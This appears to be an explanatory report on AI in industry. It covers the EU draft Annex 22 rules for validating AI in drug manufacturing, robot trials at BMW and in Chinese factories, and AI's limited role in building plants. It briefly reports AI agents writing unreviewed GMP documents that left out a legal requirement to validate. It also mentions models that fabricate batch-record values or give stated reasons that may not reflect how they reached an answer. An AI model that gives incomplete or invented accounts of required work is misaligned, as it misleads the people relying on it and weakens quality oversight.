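Many laboratory tests destroy the tablets they measure, so a company can test only a small sample of each batch. It therefore has to show in advance that the process reliably makes good tablets. This is called validation, which means showing, before routine use and against preset limits, that a process or system does what it is meant to do.

To validate a blending step, a company might make three full-size batches, take samples from ten places in the blender each time, and require the amount of drug in every sample to be within 5% of the target. If all 30 samples pass, the company can use the process at the settings it tested. If it later changes the blender or the mixing time, staff must decide whether to repeat the tests, a procedure known as change control.

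A system can be validated even if its results differ from run to run. Drapeau notes that drug companies validate biological tests whose results naturally vary, as long as they know how large the variation is and keep it within limits. But the system must stay similar enough to the one they tested for the old evidence to apply.

### What the draft allows

The proposed rules, *Annex 22*, are a six-page addition to the EU's GMP guide. EMA inspectors drafted them with PIC/S, a network of medicines inspectorates that extends well beyond Europe. They cover models that learn from data and have a "critical" use, one that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Data integrity means that records are complete, accurate and traceable to the people or machines that made them.

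The draft permits critical uses only for models that are static and deterministic. A static model stops learning before the company starts using it, while a dynamic one keeps adapting to new data. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, while a probabilistic one may not. The term "probabilistic" is confusing because a deterministic model can still report a probability. For example, an image classifier that rates a tablet 97% likely to be free of defects is deterministic if it gives 97% every time it processes the same photograph.

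The draft excludes generative AI (which produces new text, images or other content) and large language models by name. They "should not be used in critical GMP applications," but are acceptable for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. The draft does not mention agents, but an agent built on a language model would fall under the same exclusion.

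A model that qualifies must still pass a demanding validation. An expert describes its intended use, including rare inputs, and sets the pass mark before testing starts. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau thinks few companies could show this, because most have never measured how often their staff make mistakes.

The test data must cover every relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect or each factory, and carry labels that are very likely to be correct. The company must not have used any of this data to develop the model. It must also record which features of the input led to each decision, for instance with a heat map over a photograph, so that reviewers can confirm that the model relies on the right features. Where possible, the company logs a confidence score for each answer and considers marking very uncertain cases "undecided".

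The draft lets a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, and may also need to have every output reviewed.

### Rejecting tablets and reporting deviations

Checking tablets for damage fits these rules well. Suppose human inspectors catch 95% of chipped tablets and a company wants to show that a camera and an image classifier do better. If the classifier's true rate were 95%, its chance of catching 59 chipped tablets in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A perfect score on 59 new chipped tablets therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the classifier catches more than 95%. If the classifier missed one, the company would need a test of 93 tablets to show the same thing. If inspectors caught 99%, the classifier would have to catch 299 in a row. The company would also have to repeat the test for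 cracks, stains and every other type of defect, and measure how many good tablets the classifier rejects. Finding enough examples of rare defects could be the hardest part.

Now suppose that a language model drafts a report on the overheated dryer, and a qualified employee checks it.

| Requirement | Accepting or rejecting tablets | Drafting a deviation report |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Share of bad tablets caught and good ones rejected | Many acceptable texts, so experts must define which errors count |
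| Explanation | Heat map showing the suspected chip | A stated reason, which may not be the real cause of the answer |
| Confidence | Score that can be compared with actual error rates | No reliable score for the truth of each sentence |
| Human review | Undecided tablets and regular performance checks | Every report |

Whether using a language model for the report is critical depends on the task. Correcting the grammar of an investigator's account is probably not critical. Judging whether the heat did any harm probably is, because a mistake could lead to the release of a bad batch. Drapeau similarly distinguishes summarising earlier deviations for an investigator from determining the cause of a new one.

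Reviewing an AI tool's ratings one at a time may not be enough to catch its errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool read deviation reports and proposed a risk rating for each. The quality team approved every rating because each looked reasonable. But when the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site had received only medium and low ratings. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. Its reports lacked words such as "sterile", so the tool had underrated some serious incidents.

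This account comes from one consultant, who does not name the client or say whether the tool was a language model. Still, it shows why the draft calls for testing by subgroup. A test on a few dozen serious deviations from the packaging site would probably have exposed the fault before anyone relied on the tool. Reviewers who saw one rating at a time had little chance of noticing it.

### Would a frozen language model be acceptable?

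The draft presents its exclusion of language models as a consequence of its rules on static and deterministic models. If a model can give different answers from the same records on different days, a successful test is weaker evidence that its next answer will be correct. A company could try to remove this objection by keeping the model and its settings unchanged.

Most language models are already static in the draft's sense, because they do not learn while people use them. A company can control which version it uses by running its own copy of a model with publicly available parameters. It can also make the output repeatable by changing the model's temperature setting to zero. A language model normally picks each word, or part of a word, partly at random from likely candidates, but at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. Small rounding differences can still change the output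 when a server processes several requests together, but engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the calculations.

Such a model would meet both definitions, although the draft would still exclude it by name. Repeatability is a limited safeguard, because a frozen model repeats its mistakes and may change its answer if an operator words the same incident differently. The tablet classifier's answer may also change, since two photographs of one tablet are never quite identical. In both cases, the company needs to know how the model performs across the inputs it will receive.

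Drapeau identifies four other requirements that are hard for language models to meet. The first is control over changes, because a supplier that hosts a model can alter it without the customer noticing. The customer can prevent this by running a private copy. The second is independent test data, because the customer usually cannot inspect what the model learned from. Drapeau says independence cannot be proven, but the draft allows test data collected after training has ended. A company could freeze a model and test it on confidential deviation reports written later.

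The other two are harder. When someone asks a language model to explain an answer, it generates more text, which may not describe how it reached that answer. The probability it assigns to a word reflects how well the word fits the text, so a false statement can receive a high probability.

These problems matter less if the model only has to choose between "low", "medium" and "high". The company can then compare the model's scores with the right answers in several hundred past cases and send doubtful cases to a person. A frozen language model used this way could plausibly meet most of the draft's requirements, but one that writes a free-form account of what went wrong could not, at least with current methods for explaining its answers and estimating its confidence.

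### Industry's case for judging the use

Drug companies want regulators to consider what a model does and how much harm an error could cause. At a February meeting, industry associations asked for the option to use language models even in critical applications, under a "robust risk-based framework" (EMA, 2026). Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many responses to the consultation also objected to banning a particular technology outright.

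The draft already distinguishes between critical and non-critical uses, so the disagreement is mainly about critical ones. Industry reasonably objects that, for these uses, the rules would exclude a language model because of its type, even if it passed the same test as a permitted classifier.

Drapeau adds that people are variable too. Factories manage this by training staff, giving them written procedures and monitoring their work, and he suggests qualifying each person to use a specific version of a model for a specific task. Reviewers would have to show they can spot planted errors, such as an invented reference or an unsupported claim about a cause. The proposal is sensible, but the comparison with people is weak in one respect, because copies of one model may make the same mistake at every site, while employees at different factories will often make different ones.

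Regulators still have doubts about data integrity as well as variability. A model that fills a gap in a batch record with a plausible temperature has fabricated evidence, and a reviewer may have no reason to question the number. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page on its summer workshop, includes the questions the agency put to experts. The agency asked how reliably "guardrails" (controls that block or flag bad output) can catch invented data, and whether they keep working after a model is updated. It also asked for evidence that guardrails work, and whether any decisions are too critical for a language model even with guardrails and human oversight.

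### The workshop and the missing final text

The public consultation ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025, and drew about 1,300 comments on the AI rules. EMA had finished reviewing the comments by April 2026, according to Paris. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters had to decide whether to judge models by their effect on quality and patients rather than by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic.

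EMA held the workshop to help with that decision. The June 30 session was open to the public by webcast. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from the European drug industry federation EFPIA and two professional associations, ISPE and PDA, as leading all six topics. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on July 1. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that EMA may relax the exclusion, because EMA would be unlikely to spend two days on guardrails for a technology it was determined to forbid. That inference seems fair, but EMA has not committed to a decision.

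In February, EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June 16 meeting give early 2027. The inspectors must first send a final text to the European Commission, and EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for this step. On November 4, Pharmaceutical Online reported that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft. The inspectors had a meeting scheduled for November 25 and 26, but EMA does not appear to have announced that they have sent the text.

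The exclusion is therefore not yet in force. European manufacturers that use language models must still follow the existing GMP rules on computer systems and records, and their Qualified Persons must certify each batch.

### The FDA's warning letter

The FDA has not proposed a similar exclusion. According to Drapeau, its January 2025 draft guidance sets out a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible enough for a defined use. The FDA also observed the drafting of Annex 22, and in January 2026 it published joint principles with the EMA for using AI in drug development.

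According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the FDA's first action over the improper use of AI under good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules concerned a small maker of homeopathic products in Michigan. The warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), is dated April 2 and followed an October 2025 inspection. The company had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records, and had not properly reviewed them. It had also sold its products without validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors pointed this out, the owner said she hadn't known validation was legally required because the AI agent had never told her.

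The factory had much more basic problems, including insects, filth and a failure to test finished products for microbes. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well a competent manufacturer could use a language model. It does show a limit of human review, because a person who does not know the rules cannot notice that one is missing. Many novices in the laboratory trial also had difficulty noticing their chatbots' wrong answers.

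The FDA did not order the company to stop using AI. The company had already stopped production, but if it resumes, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for GMP work. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not think the letter meant that the agency opposes AI. An American manufacturer can therefore have a model draft its master production record, which the European draft might well treat as a critical use, but its quality unit is responsible for the whole record.

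## Robots on the factory floor

Five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Most repeat programmed movements, so people still do many of the jobs where parts are jumbled, soft or slightly out of place. Several companies hope to give these jobs to humanoid robots controlled by vision-language-action models. Such robots have loaded sheet metal at BMW and separated fabric in Chinese clothing factories, one narrow task at a time. Their makers publish few failure rates, and most trials with published results were too short to show that a robot is reliable enough for a production line.

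### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the towel in the basket", and produces commands for the robot's joints. Recognising the towel and deciding what to do with it can take a noticeable fraction of a second. Keeping hold of a slipping towel requires a much faster response, so many of these models have a slow part and a fast part.

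Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, uses this design in its model *Helix*. The slow part is a language model that can also interpret images. It interprets the instruction in light of the current scene and sets a subgoal, such as grasping the near edge of the towel. It passes the subgoal to the fast part as a list of numbers, whereas the language models in some other robots write it in words. The fast part combines the numbers with the latest sensor readings and sends new commands to the joints 200 times a second. If the towel slips, the fingers can tighten before the language model has processed the scene again.

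The first Helix controlled only the robot's upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a version that controls the whole robot, using cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, and the position of every joint. Figure also added a third controller for balance and coordination. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel virtual environments, and varied the conditions at random so that the controller would work on a real robot.

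The coding agents at the laboratory bench spent minutes writing a program for each new movement. A vision-language-action model is much faster because it produces movements directly, but it first has to learn them from examples. A language model's knowledge of words and objects helps the robot choose the right towel, but not judge how hard to grip it.

### Why data on touch and force are scarce

Companies use remote-controlled demonstrations, robot trials and videos of people to teach these models how to move a robot. In a demonstration, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and joint movements, and the model learns to predict the movements from the images. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time.

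In a robot trial, the robot attempts the task itself, and training reinforces whatever led to success. The model can learn to recover from its own mistakes, which a skilled operator rarely makes. But someone has to put everything back after each attempt, and a bad attempt can break something. Human video is much cheaper to collect because people can film their hands while doing chores. However, a human hand doesn't move quite like a robot's, and a video doesn't show how hard the fingers are pressing.

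Touch data is scarcer than text. People wrote text for their own purposes and put it online, but hardly anyone had a reason to record the forces on their fingertips while folding laundry. Touch readings also depend on the sensor and the shape of the hand, so data from one robot may be of little use to another. Yet tasks are often difficult because they require the right amount of force. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Lou Lingtong, general manager of the Chinese sewing-technology company Aitu, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu. Too much force deforms it, and with too little the robot cannot hold it.

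Recordings of human behaviour accumulate much faster than robot data, reflecting the difference in cost. Xinhua reports that a training centre in the Chinese city of Cixi has 40 robots and expects to provide just over 90 hours of effective robot training a day, or little more than two hours per robot. Figure first tried to buy data, but vendors could not supply enough of sufficient quality and variety, according to its *Introducing Index*. It now collects recordings of human behaviour through a phone app. These arrive at about 35 minutes every second, according to the company's figures in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. At that rate, Figure would collect about 50,000 hours a day, more than 500 times the output expected in Cixi.

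In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found that human recordings made a robot more capable only after its model had learned from a sufficiently diverse set of robot data. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces from first-person human video alone, but navigation does not require gripping objects.

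### Loading sheet metal at BMW

In 2025, Figure's second-generation robot, Figure 02, worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. A person previously did this loading. The robot had about two seconds to place each part within 5 millimetres of its target position.

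Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the totals for the 11-month project. The robot ran ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, worked for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. BMW and Figure used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

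Figure set three targets for its robots: complete each cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading; place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles; and finish every shift without a person having to pause or reset them. Assembly Magazine noted that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these targets, so people sometimes mistake the targets for results.

The totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or one for each car. Spread over 1,250 hours, that is one cycle every 150 seconds. A robot that kept to 84 seconds without a break would have completed about 53,600 cycles in that time. The totals can't establish whether the robot kept up the required pace, because the hours may include time spent waiting for the line and the published figures are rounded.

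The forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small, hot space, failed more often than any other part. Figure redesigned it for its next robot and describes hardware failures overall as "minimal". Salvador notes that BMW also had to adapt the factory, installing extra safety barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage.

### Sorting parts in 2026

BMW announced a second Spartanburg project in June 2026, using the newer Figure 03 robot. Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the robot takes unsorted components from large containers and puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the line, where people fit the parts.

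Sorting parts is a better use for an adaptive robot than loading sheet metal. The parts shift and overlap in their containers, and Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* argues that a fixed series of programmed movements cannot sort them reliably. The robot also has to step sideways while holding a part in both hands, and then pull a heavy cart.

Ulrich Wieland, who runs production control and logistics at the plant, told the New York Times that the robot was still slower than a person in August but that development was moving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* reports that the robot works for four to five hours on a charge, so two of them take turns. BMW told the magazine that it was still validating the application and gave no target for the number of robots.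 For comparison, more than 2,000 people work in the plant's logistics operations, which handle 34,000 part numbers, according to Automotive Logistics' *BMW rides the path of logistics automation*. BMW has also started a humanoid pilot in Leipzig, its first in Europe, according to Leggett (2026) in *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*.

Not everyone agrees that these jobs need a humanoid. Ben Armstrong of MIT's Industrial Performance Center thinks simpler machines could do many repetitive jobs more cheaply, and told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing arms and hands on machines that don't walk, and its product chief, Sterling Anderson, has doubted that legs are useful in a factory. Armstrong's argument is strongest for work like the sheet-metal job, where the same parts go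 to the same place thousands of times. It is weaker for sorting mixed parts, which is harder to do with simple machines. That is one reason BMW still has so many people doing it.

### Trials in Chinese factories

Some Chinese companies have published more specific results, though these are also self-reported. Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric, lift them, lay them flat and line them up for sewing. Aitu told Xinhua that, for one type of fabric and one category of product, its robots separate the pieces successfully 97% of the time, and more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets quality standards. The company estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months.

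PIABOT Robotics reports that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in eight hours at a large electronics manufacturer, or one task every 12.6 seconds. On another line, a G2 cuts screw threads inside the holes of aluminium seat-belt components. The robot takes as little as 12.9 seconds per cycle, compared with about 18 when a worker did it.

At 12.9 seconds, the robot would produce 40% more parts per hour than the worker. But "as little as" suggests that this was the robot's best time, while the worker's 18 seconds appears to be typical. Comparing their output over a whole shift, accounting for stops and rejected parts, would be fairer. The result also doesn't show how the robot compares with a purpose-built tapping machine, which a factory could buy if it needed enough identical parts. A humanoid would make more sense where the part changes too often to justify such a machine.

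Agibot, a large Shanghai robot maker, ran eight robots around the clock from June 23 to 28 on a line that makes tablet computers. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that they loaded, unloaded and transferred parts to within a millimetre and distinguished good products from faulty ones with 100% success. The 100% figure means little without the number of products checked, especially the number of faulty ones. Setting up the first workstation took about four months, and copying it took one to two weeks.

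Lou says that humanoid robots can perform individual processes well but cannot run an entire production flow without people. He expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 showing that the robots work in single processes. Reflections and dust can interfere with their cameras, and long shifts wear out or overheat their parts.

### What the success rates mean for a production line

A robot that succeeds 97% of the time fails about 30 times in 1,000 attempts. At the G2's pace, it would fail about 68 times in an eight-hour shift. If a person needed two minutes to clear each failure, clearing them all would take more than two hours per shift.

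A robot can complete a run without errors and still have an error rate above zero. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, after n successes and no failures, the error rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. For the G2's 2,283 tasks, that limit is about 0.13%, so the robot might almost never fail, or it might fail about three times per shift.

PIABOT would need about 34,000 tasks without an error, or 15 shifts, to show with the same confidence that the robot fails less than once in a five-shift week. Even that calculation assumes that the company did not pick its best day to report, that the tasks are independent, and that conditions stay the same. A new batch of parts or low winter sun through a window could cause many failures in a row.

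Production lines need low error rates because each station depends on the one before it. BMW Group says its Spartanburg plant builds more than 1,500 vehicles a day, or about one a minute around the clock. In *Smart Data Analytics*, a BMW press release about preventing breakdowns, Hemmerle says every minute saved means another vehicle built. Factories usually keep some finished parts in reserve between stations, so a fault at one station need not stop the plant. Once the reserve runs out, the later stations have to wait while the company still pays their workers.

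Suppose a robot has to complete a cycle every 84 seconds, as at Spartanburg, there is no reserve, and every failure stops the line for five minutes. Each stop then reduces output by three or four cars. The last column below shows the loss over a ten-hour shift.

| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Failures in 2,283 tasks | Cars lost per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 30 | 68 | 41 |
| 99% | 10 | 23 | 15 |
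| 99.87% | 1.3 | 3 | 2 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A failure usually costs less when the robot notices it and can try again, as when it misses a piece of fabric. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. In practice, whatever made the first attempt fail may also spoil the second. The most expensive failures are the ones nobody notices, such as a misplaced panel that a robot then welds to the car.

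Workers make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would include their error rate. But a worker who drops a part usually picks it up and carries on, losing a few seconds. Conventional robots avoid many failures because they face much less variation than adaptive robots do.

### In 30 unfamiliar homes

A factory can train a robot for months on one workstation, but getting the robot to work well in a new place is harder. *π0.5* (2025), from the robot-model developer Physical Intelligence, calls generalisation a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity, because every home has different objects in different places.

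In September 2026, Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed, and fold towels and put them in a basket. They had learned these tasks elsewhere, and the task training data included neither the test homes nor the toys, towels and bedding used there. The scoring was strict, according to 腾讯科技. For example, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure.

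The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If the trials were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. An otherwise identical model that had not first been trained on Index, Figure's collection of human behaviour, succeeded in 9%. Figure ran the test itself, but the comparison is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot in unfamiliar places.

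Figure built Helix 02 on an existing model trained on images and text, but trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on Index before teaching it the three tasks. Helix 2.5's ability to cope with new homes therefore did not come from a language model. The test did not include a version built on one, so it doesn't show which approach works better.

A robot's success rate on a long task is also lower than its success rate on each movement. If Helix 2.5 succeeded at tidying living rooms 56% of the time, its overall rate, and each of 14 toys was an independent chance to fail, it would have handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time, close to Aitu's 97% for fabric. To tidy 99% of living rooms, it would need to handle more than 99.9% of the toys correctly.

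Homes are more varied than factories, so the 56% success rate doesn't predict how well the robot would do on a production line. Figure's previous model reached about the same rate at a single site, but it needed data collected there and twice as much data for adapting it to the tasks. Better generalisation could reduce the time a manufacturer spends setting up each workstation, which would matter most to factories that change their products often. The robot would still have to become far more reliable after being moved, as Salvador also concludes for household chores.

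### Robots shipped and robots at work

Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to data from the research firm Omdia reported in Fortune (2026). Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. The firm's third-quarter count, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), was more than 16,000, which brings the nine-month total to over 38,000.

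Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of these robots shipped in the first half were for entertainment, performances, data collection or research. Manufacturing accounted for 13%, and warehouses and logistics for 5%. Those two shares add up to about 4,000 robots in six months, while factories install more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots a year. Shops, theme parks and other public places drove most of the growth in the third quarter.

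Other counts differ, partly because firms define categories differently. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 shipments in the first half, more than 70% of them for "industrial and commercial" uses. That category may well include robots that greet customers or guide visitors. Another research firm, IDC (2026), found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, with only early pilots in manufacturing and logistics.

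Counts also depend on which robots qualify as humanoids. The Chinese company UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only 921 were full-size, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). TechNode's count includes fewer than 5,000 robots from makers other than Agibot and Unitree, so it must exclude most of UBTECH's smaller robots.

There seems to be no reliable count of humanoids doing productive work. The roughly 4,000 that went to factories and warehouses include robots in pilots, in training and possibly in storage. Agibot had built 15,000 robots by June, yet the factory deployment its executives highlighted in July was the six-day trial with eight robots. They told China Daily that the main obstacle to wider commercial use was now finding enough profitable work for the robots, rather than making them.

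### What people do in UBTECH's robot factory

UBTECH opened a factory to make industrial humanoid robots in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou on September 12, 2026. The factory can make 10,000 robots a year, at a rate of one every ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). The company describes it as "robots building robots".

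The humanoids in the factory mostly fetch and carry. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026), citing a company statement, reports that UBTECH's Cruzr robots unload and stack pallets, and load and move materials. Final assembly relies on other equipment, including robot arms designed to work beside people, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and manipulators that help bear loads. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) adds that automated stations tighten more than 2,000 fasteners and record the force on each. The Cruzr robots move on wheels, which supports General Motors' doubts about legged robots.

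Gasgoo reports that the robots work alongside human staff, but it is not clear how many people the factory employs. Judging by the equipment, people probably still position many of the parts, connect the cables and fit the covers. A load-bearing manipulator normally takes the weight of a part while a person guides it into place, and a rotating worktable gives a person or a robot arm access from every side. People presumably also repair machines and correct faults found during each robot's final test, which lasts more than four hours.

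According to Le Fil Robotique, UBTECH has so far shown a pace of one robot every ten minutes only in simulation and during start-up. At that pace, the factory would need about 19 eight-hour shifts to build as many full-size robots as UBTECH sold in the first half of 2026.

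## Building a factory

Building a large plant takes years, and language models help most at the start, when much of the work is design and paperwork. Robots have taken on a few repetitive outdoor jobs. Excavators with empty cabs began paid work on American building sites in August 2026, and installation robots have roughly doubled the number of solar panels each worker installs. People still do nearly all the work inside the building, including the machine installation that delayed the first Arizona plant of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Halving the time before construction began would have shortened that project by only about 10%.

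### From an empty site to a working plant

A company first picks a site with enough land, water and power, then designs the plant, applies for permits and asks the utility for a grid connection. It orders the equipment with the longest delivery times early, often before the design is complete. Contractors level the ground, put up the structure and install the services, such as electricity, water, air and gases. Technicians then install the production machines. Finally, the company qualifies the plant by running tests to show that it reliably makes good products.

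| Stage | What language models can do | What autonomous machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Compare land, water and power records | Survey the ground from the air | Negotiate and buy |
| Design | Draft specifications, check drawings against building codes | – | Choose the design and sign it |
| Permits | Draft files, flag missing documents, sort public comments | – | Review and decide |
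| Grid connection | Draft the application | – | Study the extra load, build the line |
| Equipment orders | Compare bids, track deliveries | – | Commit the money, build the equipment |
| Earthworks | Help to plan the work | Dig and load trucks | Drive the trucks, do the precise digging |
| Structure | Update the schedule | Inspect progress, help lay bricks | Erect steel, pour concrete |
| Services | Look for clashes between drawings | Mark floors, drill some holes | Run pipes, ducts and cables |
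| Production machines | Find instructions, draft checklists | Very little | Move, level, connect and adjust the machines |
| Qualification | Analyse test data, draft reports | Run test batches on the new machines | Fix faults, approve the results |

The second column lists what models can plausibly do. Permitting is the only one of these stages with many published measurements. There seems to be little evidence on whether models make construction schedules more accurate or get equipment delivered sooner.

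### Drafting and checking permit files

In the United States, a project that needs federal land, money or approval may require an environmental impact statement, a long report on its likely effects. These statements usually take two to four years, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). The laboratory has built PermitAI, a set of AI tools to search past statements, sort public comments and test how well models draft new statements.

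In the drafting test, agents had to read technical reports hundreds of pages long, cross-check them and write sections that met legal and technical criteria, TechInformed reports. Nineteen experts judged that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of the drafting time, according to slides from the US Department of Energy. If a statement takes three years and drafting takes half of that, a 15% cut in drafting time would save less than three months. Current agents could well save more than the ones in the test, but even instant drafting would leave 18 months of field surveys, consultation and decisions.

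The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a conservation group, warns that past statements may contain outdated assumptions or weak analysis of a project's cumulative effects, and that a model relying on them could repeat those mistakes faster. The group also notes that PermitAI does not determine whether a project complies with all the relevant laws.

Cities are also trying AI on ordinary building permits. One new tool was 87% accurate at finding missing items in applications and 92% accurate at judging whether designs complied with the rules, according to Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026). If the second figure applies to individual checks, the tool would get about eight wrong in a design that needs 100, so a reviewer still has to look at the design. Such a tool may help most before applicants submit anything, because an incomplete application can add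 weeks of waiting. Everett, a city near Seattle, is expanding its own AI pilot, according to Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits* (2026), but that pilot is for housing, and a chip plant needs many more kinds of approval.

### A chip plant in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and started construction in April 2021, with production due in 2024. In July 2023 its then chairman, Mark Liu, said production would slip to 2025, KTAR reported. *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* (Shilov, 2023) attributes the delay to a shortage of people with the specialised skills to install equipment in a chip factory. TSMC sent hundreds of experienced people from Taiwan to help. It later reported that volume production had begun in the fourth quarter of 2024, earlier than Liu had predicted.

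TSMC also pushed back its second Arizona factory, from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. Liu again blamed a shortage of skilled labour, as well as difficulty securing US government funding (Construction Dive, 2023). As of July 2026, TSMC planned to start moving machines into the factory in the fourth quarter of that year (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). It is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2027 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

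TSMC finished most of the first factory before AI agents could do much useful work. The project is therefore a poor test of how much time current models could save, but it does show how the time was spent.

### A data centre in Texas

The Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, took much less time to build. The developer Crusoe began construction for Oracle and OpenAI in June 2024, and Crusoe (2025) says the first two buildings had power within a year. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* dates the first 200-megawatt phase to September 2025. Crusoe may be giving the date the power was switched on, and Cleanview the date the site opened for use.

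Construction of six more buildings began in March 2025. Data Center Dynamics reported that they were planned for completion in mid-2026, but by January the whole campus was expected to be finished at the end of the year, according to Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that by November 1 the site was operating with about 824 megawatts of power for its computers.

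Crusoe could probably build this quickly because the campus was already planned for 1.2 gigawatts, it could repeat much the same building eight times, and it did not depend entirely on the grid. Epoch AI reports that the site runs on grid power and natural gas burned on site. An application for a 360.5-megawatt gas plant there dates from January 2025, seven months after construction began, according to notes by the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

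Labour was plentiful as well. Crusoe thanked 7,000 electricians, builders and other tradespeople who came to the site daily, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. A data centre is also simpler to equip than a chip plant. Its computers arrive in racks that technicians can connect in much the same way each time, while a chip plant needs hundreds of different machines, supplied with very pure gases and chemicals, in a nearly dust-free room. There appears to be no published evidence that AI sped up either project's construction.

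### The critical path

Some construction tasks can be done at the same time, but others must wait until earlier ones are finished. The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest, and its length determines when the factory can open. Speeding up a task on this path brings the opening forward until another chain becomes the longest. Speeding up any other task saves labour but does not change the opening date.

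Three durations can be roughly estimated from the timeline of TSMC's first Arizona factory. The middle date in that timeline is December 2022, when the company held a ceremony for the arrival of the first machines.

| Period | Months |
|---|---|
| Announcement to start of construction | 11 |
| Start of construction to first machines | 20 |
| First machines to volume production | 23 |
| Total | 54 |

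Suppose that design and permits took up all 11 months before construction, and that nothing else could start until they were finished. Halving that time would save 5.5 months. The plant would open after 48.5 months instead of 54, making the project 1.1 times as fast.

The true saving could be larger, because design and permit work continue during construction. If waiting for documents after April 2021 had delayed completion by another six months, halving that delay too would save three more months, for a total of 8.5 months.

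The saving could also be smaller. Suppose the utility had needed 52 months from the announcement to connect the site, however quickly TSMC did its paperwork. This would not have delayed the original schedule. If the paperwork had taken half as long, the rest of the plant would have been ready after 48.5 months but would have had to wait for power until month 52, reducing the saving to two months.

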